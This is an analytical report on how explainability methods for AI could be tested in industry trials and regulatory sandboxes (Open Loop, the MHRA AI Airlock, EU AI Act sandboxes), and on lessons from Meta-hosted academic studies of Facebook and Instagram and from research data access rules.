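Open Loop is a Meta-supported programme that tests possible technology rules on companies before governments adopt them. From April 2020 to March 2021, it worked on explainability with two Singaporean regulators, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission. *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Andrade, 2022) describes the trial.

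Most of the 12 participants came through a start-up programme that Meta already ran with the first of these regulators. The organisers wanted a mix of countries, sizes and industries, and also selected for interest in explainability. The group included the Indonesian online marketplace Bukalapak, the facial-recognition company Nodeflux, the Singapore branch of the consultancy Deloitte, a polytechnic with a chatbot for applicants, and Meta itself.

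The participants worked from Singapore's voluntary guidance on AI, the Model AI Governance Framework and its self-assessment guide, which the organisers had condensed into a shorter text. Each participant went through three stages:

1. It specified who the explanation was for, when that person would get it, what it was meant to achieve and what it would contain. For example, a customer who complains might need the reasons for a decision in order to challenge it.
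2. It chose a technical method for producing the explanation, with help from outside mentors.
3. It designed the screen on which the explanation would appear and planned how to present it.

The organisers followed the work remotely through an app, which they used to set questions and small tasks, collect short videos and arrange interviews.

Participants generally found the guidance easy to read but hard to act on. They wanted more detailed instructions, examples of failure and ways to measure their progress. One asked whether there were any accepted numerical indicators of explainability. Many of the researchers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had the same difficulty.

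### What the companies designed

The designs differed so much that "explanation" hardly seems to describe them all:

- **QSearch** helps brands choose influencers for advertising campaigns. Its design ranked the factors that its model expected to affect a campaign and let clients change them to see a new forecast.
- **Evercomm** monitors industrial equipment. Its system recommended responses to faults, and equipment managers could accept or reject each recommendation. The model would then learn from their answers.
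- **Trabble** runs hotel check-in software. Its design told guests what conditions the system needed to read a passport photograph properly.
- **Halosis** makes an assistant that answers online shoppers. Its design told sellers what the assistant did and let them choose between using it and replying themselves.
- **Nodeflux** demonstrated a feature that would give customers an explanation when its facial recognition made a false match.

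QSearch's design most resembles the interpretability tools in the fraud experiments. Clients could learn a lot about the model by changing its inputs, but they might also mistake its forecasts for facts about their customers. The system had found that the factors correlated with results, but changing them wouldn't necessarily lead to sales.

Halosis's design, by contrast, disclosed that software was answering and listed the advantages of using it. This may help a seller decide whether to switch the assistant on, but it doesn't explain why the assistant gave a particular reply, and it could easily turn into advertising.

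The trial couldn't establish whether any of these designs helped people. The report's executive summary includes tests with the intended audience in the last stage, but according to a later chapter, the participants ran out of time and resources for these tests. Selected companies gave demonstrations instead, using mock-ups, design drafts and technical documents. Some of the explanations were unfinished or not yet part of the product.

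This weakens the report's advice on design. Participants recommended pictures, simple language, and explanations that start short and offer more detail on request. The advice is plausible, but it is based on what developers thought would work, which is even weaker evidence than users' own preferences.

Andrade acknowledges that asking every participant to prepare explanations for two situations proved too much work, and that the organisers probably underestimated the time needed for the technical part. Companies' commitment also varied with their other priorities during the pandemic. He recommends one situation per company in future, which is sensible for any host that depends on busy staff.

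### The trade-offs and the missing costs

Participants reported four ways in which explaining a system could conflict with something else they wanted:

- **Security:** people could use the information to cheat the system. Some companies wanted to keep certain details secret for this reason, but others doubted that an explanation simple enough for ordinary users would help an attacker.
- **Accuracy:** a simpler model is often easier to explain but may perform worse.
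- **Trade secrets:** publishing source code would reveal it to competitors. Nodeflux, Bukalapak and Deloitte were among those who thought explanations should take priority when a system could seriously affect people's safety or lives.
- **Understanding:** a very detailed explanation can confuse people or make them more suspicious. Bukalapak suggested starting with the simplest version and letting people ask for more.

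The companies reported conflicts they expected or experienced, but the trial didn't measure how large those conflicts were. A company that says an explainable model would be less accurate could have built both versions and compared them.

Andrade argues that explanations require significant spending on engineering and compliance, and one participant called the overall effort and cost "unclear and uncertain". He recommends that governments and companies develop a standard way to estimate costs, including salaries, equipment and outside services. The trial would have been a good opportunity to start, since the organisers were already in regular contact with participants and could have asked them to record their hours.

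### Meta's role in the findings

Meta sponsored Open Loop, designed and ran the trial, and took part with a Facebook feature that lets people prioritise posts from chosen friends. It also supported TTC Labs, the design group that coached companies on their final presentations. The regulators gave policy advice and took part in the main meetings, but the trial was not an independent evaluation.

Meta has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and several of the report's recommendations would suit it. These are that governments should involve companies in writing policy, consider the cost of explanations and run more trials of this kind. The report also cites an interactive guide to Instagram's ranking system as a good example of visual explanation. Meta built that guide outside the trial, and the report gives no evidence that it improved anyone's understanding.

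The recommendations may still be right, but findings that don't obviously help the sponsor deserve more weight. These include the failure to test with users and the view among some companies that safety should outweigh trade secrets. The participants were unusually interested in explainability and had free mentoring. If they struggled to finish, an ordinary company following the same guidance would probably find it at least as hard.

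### A proposal for the US government

*Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed a testbed for AI systems that American federal agencies buy to serve the public. The standards body NIST would run it. An agency would submit a description of the model, its purpose, its training data and the people it affects. A team including engineers, social scientists and lawyers would then design a test for that model and write a "report card" on its results, limitations and likely failures.

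The proposal is mainly about security and whether systems keep working in new conditions. Huang notes that engineers often can't explain why a model succeeded or failed, which makes the model hard to check, but she doesn't propose testing any tools that might help them. She also rejects a uniform set of tests because the systems have different uses. Separate tests are reasonable for deciding whether an agency should use a particular model, but for comparing explanation methods they would recreate DARPA's problem of a different test for every project.

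Some of the services she lists could still make good hosts. The National Park Service was planning an AI guide for visitors, and a misleading explanation of why it suggested a trail would usually do little harm. The Social Security Administration's tools for finding people who may qualify for benefits would be much riskier, because someone could miss out on money without knowing it.

### From testing products to comparing methods

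Companies use a TEF to find out whether their own products are good enough, and Open Loop tested whether companies could follow a set of guidelines. Neither programme was set up to find out which explanation method works best. Two agrifoodTEF customers may bring different products, examples and users, so their audit reports can't be used to rank their explanation methods. Open Loop's participants each chose their own audience and purpose, and none had a comparison arm.

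Researchers have some access to the European facilities. TEF-Health accepts applications from research organisations that develop AI for healthcare, but its current discounts are only for small and medium-sized companies. A group working on a general method for explaining models would probably need a partner with a product.

With such a partner, the farming network could host a useful experiment. One irrigation system would give every grower the same recommendations, and the researchers would randomly assign growers to one of three explanation methods or to no explanation. The researchers would include some recommendations they knew were wrong and measure how often growers rejected those while still following the good ones. Growers could judge past cases first, so bad advice wouldn't damage a crop.

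The partner would also have to agree to publication before the experiment began. TEF-Health assures customers that they will own the intellectual property created during testing and that "results stay with them". These terms make sense for a company developing a product, but they would also let it keep an unfavourable comparison private.

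## Regulators' sandboxes and medical AI

Companies that sell AI to hospitals must satisfy regulators as well as customers, but it is often unclear how rules written for older products apply to AI. Some regulators address this with a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under agreed conditions. The firm gets advice and sometimes protection from penalties, and the regulator learns how its rules work on new kinds of products. Sandboxes cover serious uses of AI that outside researchers rarely have access to. Britain's medicines regulator has used one to examine explanations of a cancer tool.

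### The financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, runs a sandbox where firms can test products on real customers. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions:

- **In scope:** the product is intended for the UK market and either involves a regulated financial activity or supports firms that carry one out.
- **Genuine innovation:** it is new, or clearly different from what is already on sale.
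- **Consumer benefit:** customers gain something, such as a lower price, without undue risk.
- **Readiness:** the firm has a developed test plan, enough resources, safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them if something goes wrong.
- **Need for support:** the product doesn't fit easily into the existing rules, or the firm has no other way to get the regulator's help.

The readiness condition would suit any testbed that involves the public. The requirement that applicants need support would exclude a lot of interpretability research, because the FCA counts it against an applicant if live testing isn't necessary to answer the question. A bank that wants to compare two explanations of its credit model can use past credit applications, and it may have no question about the rules.

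Places are scarce. The ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* reports more than 630 applications since the FCA began accepting them year-round, and 31 firms admitted to recent cohorts. The two figures may cover different periods, so they don't give an acceptance rate.

Admission to the FCA's sandbox seems to help firms raise money. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, compared with firms that hadn't entered. The FCA chooses firms it considers promising, so some of them might have attracted investors anyway. The result also doesn't show whether customers were better off.

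### How the AI Airlock chose its products

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced its own sandbox, the AI Airlock, in May 2024. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) sets out criteria much like the FCA's. The product had to be an innovative AI medical device that could benefit patients, raised a regulatory challenge and was ready to try. Applicants also needed the right to sell it in the UK and had to commit to working with the MHRA throughout. For anything beyond a workshop, they had to provide their own data and a place to run the test.

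About 40 organisations applied during a two-week window in autumn 2024. Most were companies with 50 employees or fewer, and only three were universities or other academic institutions. The MHRA shortlisted nine and admitted five, one of which dropped out when it became insolvent. The other four completed the pilot:

| Product | What it does | What the pilot examined |
|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips) | Drafts the summary of a radiology report | Whether a language model can write and grade artificial reports for use in testing |
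| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) | Answers doctors' questions from national guidelines | Whether tying answers to the guidelines prevents invented ones |
| OncoFlow (OncoFlow) | Summarises cancer records and suggests treatments | How to explain its output, and whether explainability costs performance |
| FAMOS (Newton's Tree) | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Whether a dashboard can reveal problems before they cause harm |

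The Airlock offered three kinds of test. In a simulation, experts discussed a product in a workshop. In a virtual test, the company ran its software on real or artificial data. In a real-world test, the product ran in a hospital in shadow mode, meaning that staff didn't use its output to make decisions about patients. Shadow mode is a good way to study a high-stakes task at low risk, but it can't show what clinicians would do if they relied on the product.

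### Explanations for cancer specialists

OncoFlow is designed for meetings where a team of specialists decides how to treat a cancer patient. One part extracts facts from hospital reports, and another matches them to treatment guidelines. For the pilot, a London hospital trust supplied 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports on breast cancer patients, with identifying details removed. The tests ran on OncoFlow's own cloud servers in simulated meeting conditions, so the results didn't affect anyone's treatment.

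The company expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain than large language models but to perform worse. It did perform worse, because it could pick out dates and numbers but couldn't connect a tumour's characteristics with findings elsewhere in the records. The best language model setup extracted information with up to 90% accuracy.

The pilot's test plan included measures of how well users could trace and understand a decision, but the report gives no scores for them. The pilot therefore doesn't show how much explainability, if any, a hospital gives up by choosing the more accurate system.

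OncoFlow tried several kinds of explanation:

- Charts made with SHAP, LIME and a SHAP variant showed which facts had most influence on the output. For data extraction, SHAP ranked the spread of cancer to distant organs and the tumour's HER2 status (a protein test that guides treatment) highest.
- The model wrote out the steps by which it reached an answer.
- Treatment suggestions quoted the guideline passages that the software had retrieved.

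The quoted passages are probably the most useful to a busy specialist, who can check whether the guideline supports the suggestion without knowing anything about the model. But the passages can support the suggestion without showing how the model produced it. The written steps have a similar weakness, because a language model can give a sensible account of its reasoning that doesn't match what it computed.

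Clinicians reviewed the outputs, but the report omits the number of reviewers and their ratings. It gives more detail about a survey of 16 clinicians about what they wanted from such tools. Twelve called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. All but one valued knowing how much weight the model gave each clinical feature.

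According to the MHRA, that last answer validates the relevance of tools like SHAP and LIME. The answer shows that clinicians want this kind of information, but the information may not improve their decisions, since the fraud analysts also valued explanations that didn't improve theirs. The report also concludes that explanations "enhanced user trust and understanding". That claim is at best a reasonable guess, because OncoFlow's case study describes no group that worked without explanations and no test of understanding.

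### A better comparison in the same pilot

AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline more rigorously, though the rigorous part of the test didn't evaluate explanations. UK doctors put clinical questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which one they were using. Reviewers found invented or wrongly sourced content in 23 of ChatGPT's 436 answers and in none of SmartGuideline's 436.

AutoMedica assessed explanations separately, in a live session with 19 trainee family doctors from Surrey. The trainees tried the tool on real clinical queries, and 83% felt its answers had moderate or strong explainability, though the published percentages fit 18 respondents better than 19. The session had no comparison group, and the trainees gave opinions instead of making decisions that could be scored. AutoMedica could have used its first design here too, by hiding the guideline references from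 half the doctors and measuring how many wrong answers each half accepted.

Researchers could also measure how users' agreement with an AI changes over time. In the FAMOS study, Newton's Tree recorded how often staff at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow agreed with AI readings of past chest X-rays. Agreement rose in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees who sometimes worked at night, while three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience and all four worked during the day.

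The case study says the Glasgow trend may suggest automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. The report's summary presents this as a finding of over-reliance, although the analysis was still incomplete. Rising agreement could also mean the trainees were learning from a system that was usually right. Including X-rays that the AI was known to have misread would distinguish these two possibilities and also show whether an explanation helps tired staff notice a mistake.

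### What the experts said about explanations

In March 2025, the MHRA held an online workshop on explainability, with OncoFlow as the example. The participants came from the health service, government, universities and industry. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that they thought clinicians mainly need reasons for a particular recommendation, while regulators need an account of how the model behaves overall. They also wanted short summaries that users could expand.

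Participants were less sure about SHAP and LIME. The factors these methods pick out may not match how a doctor reasons, and users would need to understand the explanation method as well as the model. Some participants proposed comparing several methods, since agreement between them might be a sign of reliability. Agreement is a weak sign because two methods can share a flaw, and disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Changing a fact in the patient's record and checking whether the output changes would be a more informative test.

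The workshop also recommended carefully testing explanation tools with their users. The pilot had done little of this, partly because its testing stage lasted only a few months.

### The later phases

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* had offered up to four places, but the agency chose seven candidates from 51 applications. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) groups them under three problems: keeping a product within its intended purpose, judging AI that analyses patient samples, and managing updates and monitoring after a product goes on sale. Explainability was not one of the three. Four of the seven candidates took part only in simulation workshops.

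TORTUS, which writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients, tried two safety features first in a virtual test and then in shadow mode. Both worked in the virtual test. In shadow mode, the feature that removed invented content still worked, but the one that blocked attempts to manipulate the system had no significant effect, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. An explanation tool could likewise do well offline but have little effect in real use if researchers test it on mistakes that rarely occur.

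Participants in the second phase also expected people to check an AI less carefully as it proved reliable. If they are right, a one-day test may overstate how carefully clinicians will examine an explanation six months later.

On 6 October 2026, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of its AI Airlock sandbox, which will focus on monitoring products after they go on sale. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page invites academics and developers of related tools to apply, as well as device manufacturers. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government that day accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI, which shaped the themes of the new phase.

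The MHRA says the health department is funding the third phase for three years from April 2026. That should allow longer trials, which candidates in the pilot wanted.

The MHRA is starting a separate sandbox in London. The MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched* says that up to ten manufacturers will deploy products in live clinical settings under its supervision. The sandbox would be better suited to confirming that an explanation helps than to trying one for the first time.

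### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers sandboxes in Articles 57 to 59 and real-world testing outside them in Article 60. As passed in 2024, Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. Any company developing an AI system can apply if it meets the published criteria. It can apply with the organisation that will use the system or with other partners, so a university could enter with a company. Small companies normally pay nothing.

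The company and the authority agree on a plan for the trial. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the AI Act. The company is still liable for any harm to other people, and the authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what was learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act. The report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so a company can prevent other researchers from seeing an unfavourable result.

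Article 59 could help researchers more than the protection from fines does. It lets a sandbox project reuse personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose, if the project serves a substantial public interest such as diagnosing disease. The project must need the data, keep it in a protected environment and delete it afterwards, and the work must not lead to decisions about the people concerned. A comparison of explanations on past medical cases could probably meet these conditions if it were part of developing a qualifying product.

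Article 60 lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The main requirements are:

- **Approval:** the company submits a test plan to the national authority, which has to approve it. In many cases, 30 days without a reply counts as approval.
- **Registration:** the company registers the test in an EU database.
- **Time limit:** the test lasts no more than six months, with a possible extension of another six.
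- **Consent:** the people who take part give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. There is a limited exception for law enforcement.
- **Reversibility:** it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The last requirement is close to what makes a setting low-risk, but it isn't sufficient. A hospital can disregard a recommendation to delay treatment once someone notices it was a mistake, but by then the patient may have gone weeks without treatment.

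Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and most duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until those duties apply, companies can be fined for fewer things, so protection from fines is worth less to them.

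The Omnibus also moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It allows the EU's AI Office to set up a European sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It also widens the scope for real-world testing outside sandboxes, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from the trade association ACT.

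The extra year was probably necessary. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service, which found that only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox had accepted 12 high-risk systems. The count is more than a year old, so other countries may have opened sandboxes since.

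### Could sandboxes house interpretability research?

The best reason to use a sandbox is access to patient records and hospital staff. OncoFlow obtained thousands of cancer records, and Newton's Tree could observe staff at two hospitals. A university with a new explanation method would struggle to arrange either. Regulators also need the results. The MHRA wants to advise developers on which explanations suit which users, but it has very little evidence about which explanations improve decisions.

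Legal protection is a weaker reason to use a sandbox. The AI Act already exempts research and testing on products that haven't gone on sale, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. The Feedzai experiments used past payments, so they needed no sandbox. Protection matters more for later trials on live cases, where an explanation could affect what happens to someone.

Sandboxes also admit very few products. The Airlock admitted about one applicant in eight in its pilot and one in seven in its second phase. A research group would compete with companies that have a product to sell. Applicants who had to bring their own data and test environment would get little help with two of the things a shared testbed is meant to provide.

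The choice of products makes comparison harder. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot call for applications* said the agency would select products to "maximise the breadth of learning". This is sensible for a regulator that wants to find gaps in its rules, but it left one cancer tool and one guideline tool, with no explanation method tested in the same way on both. The second phase was more focused, with two or three products for each problem. Stakeholders in the pilot had suggested an even narrower focus, with all candidates working on one technology or a closely related set of questions.

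Independence is another problem. The MHRA helped design the pilot's tests but didn't see the datasets. In the second phase, the candidates carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and the analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. Outside evaluators assessed how well the programme worked in both phases, mainly by interviewing participants, but didn't check whether the products' results were right.

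The MHRA has published long reports on the Airlock that include failures and limitations, although members of its governing committees signed confidentiality agreements. Researchers can learn from these reports, but they can't rerun OncoFlow's test with a different explanation method because they don't have access to the records, the model or the clinicians.

A sandbox can also give the companies it admits an unfair advantage. Candidates told the pilot's evaluators that taking part had raised their public profile and legitimacy. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* warns firms not to apply in search of an endorsement. A company could advertise its explanations as tested with the regulator even if the test was only a survey and a workshop.

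For these reasons, sandboxes seem poorly suited to hosting a shared testbed permanently, but they could work well for particular studies. The Airlock's third phase could admit one product and several research groups. Specialists would review past breast cancer cases in which the AI had made known mistakes, and the researchers would randomly show them the AI's recommendation alone, with guideline quotations, or with a SHAP chart. They would measure how many mistakes the specialists caught, how many good recommendations they rejected and how long they took. The company would agree before the study to publish the results for every method, and the hospital would keep the cases available so that other groups could test more methods later.

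## Academic studies inside Facebook and Instagram

Sandboxes leave companies largely in control of testing their own products. Facebook has twice agreed to let outside academics study its effect on politics under rules meant to keep them independent. Neither project tested interpretability tools, but they show what can go wrong when a powerful company hosts a study and has an interest in the result.

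### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford developed Social Science One in 2018, just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold Facebook users' data to a company. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe a standoff. Outside academics can publish freely but can't get the data, while consultants inside a company get the data but usually need its approval to publish. The plan split these privileges between two groups:

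1. Facebook agreed to a general topic, starting with the effect of social media on elections and democracy.
2. A commission of senior academics looked for questions that Facebook's data could answer. Its core members signed confidentiality agreements, got access to internal information, and gave up the right to publish from it without approval.
3. The commission invited proposals from other researchers. Outside academics reviewed their scientific merit, and specialists reviewed the ethics.
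4. The commission chose the winners, who would get data from Facebook and money from a pool funded by eight foundations. They could publish without Facebook's approval.

Facebook had no say in who won, but it chose the commission's first co-chairs jointly with the foundations. It could also stop a project over risks involving users' privacy, lawsuits or its trade secrets. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to tell the public.

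By August 2019, 16 months after promising the data, Facebook still hadn't delivered it, and five of the foundations threatened to withdraw. Privacy was the main obstacle. King and Persily favoured differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. But they acknowledged that the technique wasn't ready for every kind of data. In 2020, Facebook released a large dataset on the web links its users had seen and shared.

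In September 2021, Facebook apologised to researchers because the data it had given them left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Unlike the noise added for privacy, whose size researchers knew, the missing users couldn't be allowed for until someone noticed the gap. The commission was supposed to vouch for the data, but even privileged access didn't guarantee that someone would catch a basic error.

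In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) say that an independent go-between is reasonable for highly sensitive personal data but may not be appropriate for every type of data.

### Who did what in the 2020 election study

Facebook's next project went beyond sharing data and let academics design experiments on live feeds. King and Persily recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead the academic team, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The two then recruited other members of Social Science One. Recruiting this way was efficient but left out researchers with no connection to the earlier project.

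The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject them only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta's researchers worked with the academics on the code and handled users' individual data. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company.

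Facebook (2020) also promised that the team would register its plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in free-to-read journals, and ask participants for explicit consent. The r/changemyview researchers did not ask anyone for consent before they began.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become less polarised if they see less from others who share their politics. Participants joined through invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds. For three months around the 2020 US election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Participants completed surveys before and after the election, and the analysis covered 23,377 people.

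Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The treated group also saw less uncivil language. These changes to their feeds had no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered measures of attitudes, including hostility between parties and belief in false claims. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so any change in these attitudes must have been small.

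The result is precise but narrow. The experiment couldn't show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed, or whether years of using Facebook had already shaped people's views.

Another experiment gave people a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of one ranked by Meta's algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

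### The observer's verdict

The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts and internal documents. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations, because it had "independence by permission" from Meta. Meta's own *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had full independence throughout.

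Wagner explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta supplied all the funding. The academics never had users' raw data on their own computers, although they could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. The academics learned a great deal about how the company worked, but former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything else.

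In one case, academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have provided network data and that another team on the project was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or there had been a misunderstanding.

Meta also wouldn't let the academics invent new features to test. They could switch off existing ones or ask people to leave the platforms, but they couldn't try out a new way of reducing polarisation. The same rule would be a serious problem for interpretability research, because an explanation tool is usually a new feature. A host with this rule could prevent the experiment academics wanted to run, even if it let them publish whatever they liked.

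The academics protected their credibility by refusing payment, but Wagner doubts that this would work everywhere. Researchers without well-funded universities might not be able to afford to refuse. Money from independent foundations, as in Social Science One, seems a better solution.

### The change during the experiment

In November 2020, while the chronological-feed experiment was running, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm. These "break-glass" measures aimed to slow the spread of viral content and moderate more inflammatory posts, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (Jackson, 2024). The control group was using that algorithm, so the feed that the team compared with the chronological one changed partway through.

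*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 such changes, which the original paper didn't report. Using the Facebook links dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from the election until early March 2021. The original paper had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

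By a rough calculation, the algorithmic group would have seen about 32% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological group without the emergency changes, rather than 41% fewer. Suppose the chronological group saw 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic group saw 59 among the same number of posts. The changes were in place for just over half of the experiment. If they cut untrustworthy posts by 24% during that time, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68. This assumes that the changes didn't affect the chronological feed. It also assumes that the two studies measured the same thing, but the original study counted posts from users whom the platform had repeatedly reported for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy. They note that a surge in election falsehoods could have hidden some of the changes' effect.

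The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their overall conclusions still stood. They had also warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports this reply and what Meta and Wagner told the editor of *Science*. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly, but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

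The reply is right that the random comparison remains valid for those three months. But anyone deciding whether to keep or remove Facebook's algorithm wants to know about the ordinary version, for which the experiment gives much weaker evidence. Nothing in these accounts shows that Meta made the changes to influence the study.

Critics have also objected to the academics' use of Meta's own classifications. González-Bailón and Lazer, both members of the academic team, deny in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025) that the project gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics argue that relying on a platform's classifiers makes findings harder to replicate. Both points have some merit. Nyhan and colleagues decided how to use Facebook's estimates of users' politics and disclosed that they had used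 them, but an outside team couldn't reproduce those estimates without Facebook.

Researchers ran a more recent experiment on X without the company's involvement. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that they wanted to work independently of the platform, and suspected that earlier studies had found no effect because an algorithm's influence persists after it is switched off. X is a different platform, so its results don't contradict those from Facebook, but they are a good reason not to treat Facebook's results as conclusive about feed algorithms.

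### A legal right to data

Companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. X ended free access for academics to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to provide data. About 25 services now qualify, including ChatGPT, which the EU classed as a search engine, according to conference notes by Bruns (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

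The law provides two routes. Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. For this second route, a vetted researcher must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
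- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- show that the data is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children, or measures against those risks, and use it for that purpose;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

The first route doesn't require membership of a research organisation or a commitment to publish, but in practice it has been difficult to use. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X approved only 4.7% of the requests it received. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researchers' access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that X had offered researchers only what anyone could buy for $5,000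 a month. The Commission's decision treats a wait of more than two months as undue delay, according to *Digital Services Act*, a German article on the case. The decision also lets eligible researchers collect public posts automatically without the platform's permission.

Researchers can now also sue platforms for access to data. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International free access to public data until 30 June to study risks ahead of Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. The new ruling confirms that researchers can sue in the country where they are based, but going to court is still a slow and uncertain way to get data for an election study.

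The route to non-public data is less proven. Ireland's regulator is responsible for most of the large platforms. In the first half of 2026, Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* stated that the regulator had not yet ordered a platform to release data and had reportedly rejected one application. A platform that receives an order can still ask for amendments and go to mediation.

The data may also be incomplete. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites research which found that platforms' research interfaces left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Even complete records would show only what the system did, not how it affected people. Article 40 doesn't give researchers the right to change a feed or add an explanation to it, so to run an experiment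 they still need the platform's cooperation, a change that users can make themselves, or a platform that academics run.

### Rules that protect the findings

Registering the analysis plan in advance makes it harder for either side to drop an unwelcome result or switch to a more convenient measure. In the 2020 study, the team registered its plan before the data became available, but the plan bound only the researchers, and Meta could still change the system they were studying. A host that sees the plan also knows exactly what the researchers will measure, so registration works best when the host also has to report its changes to the system.

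A ban on company vetoes should also limit the company's control over publicity and the order of publication. Meta steered the academics towards finishing the feed experiments first. Its researchers had expected these to show the smallest effects. The order had an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyse, but it meant that the first headlines suited Meta. Meta also wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, before the papers came out, but waited after the academics objected. Wagner thought the eventual statement went further than the evidence. The same problem could recur with the project's 2026 study, which found that most users rarely saw content from untrustworthy sources. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warns that platforms may use the study to clear themselves of blame. The parties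 could agree on the order of papers in advance and delay company statements until readers can check them against the results.

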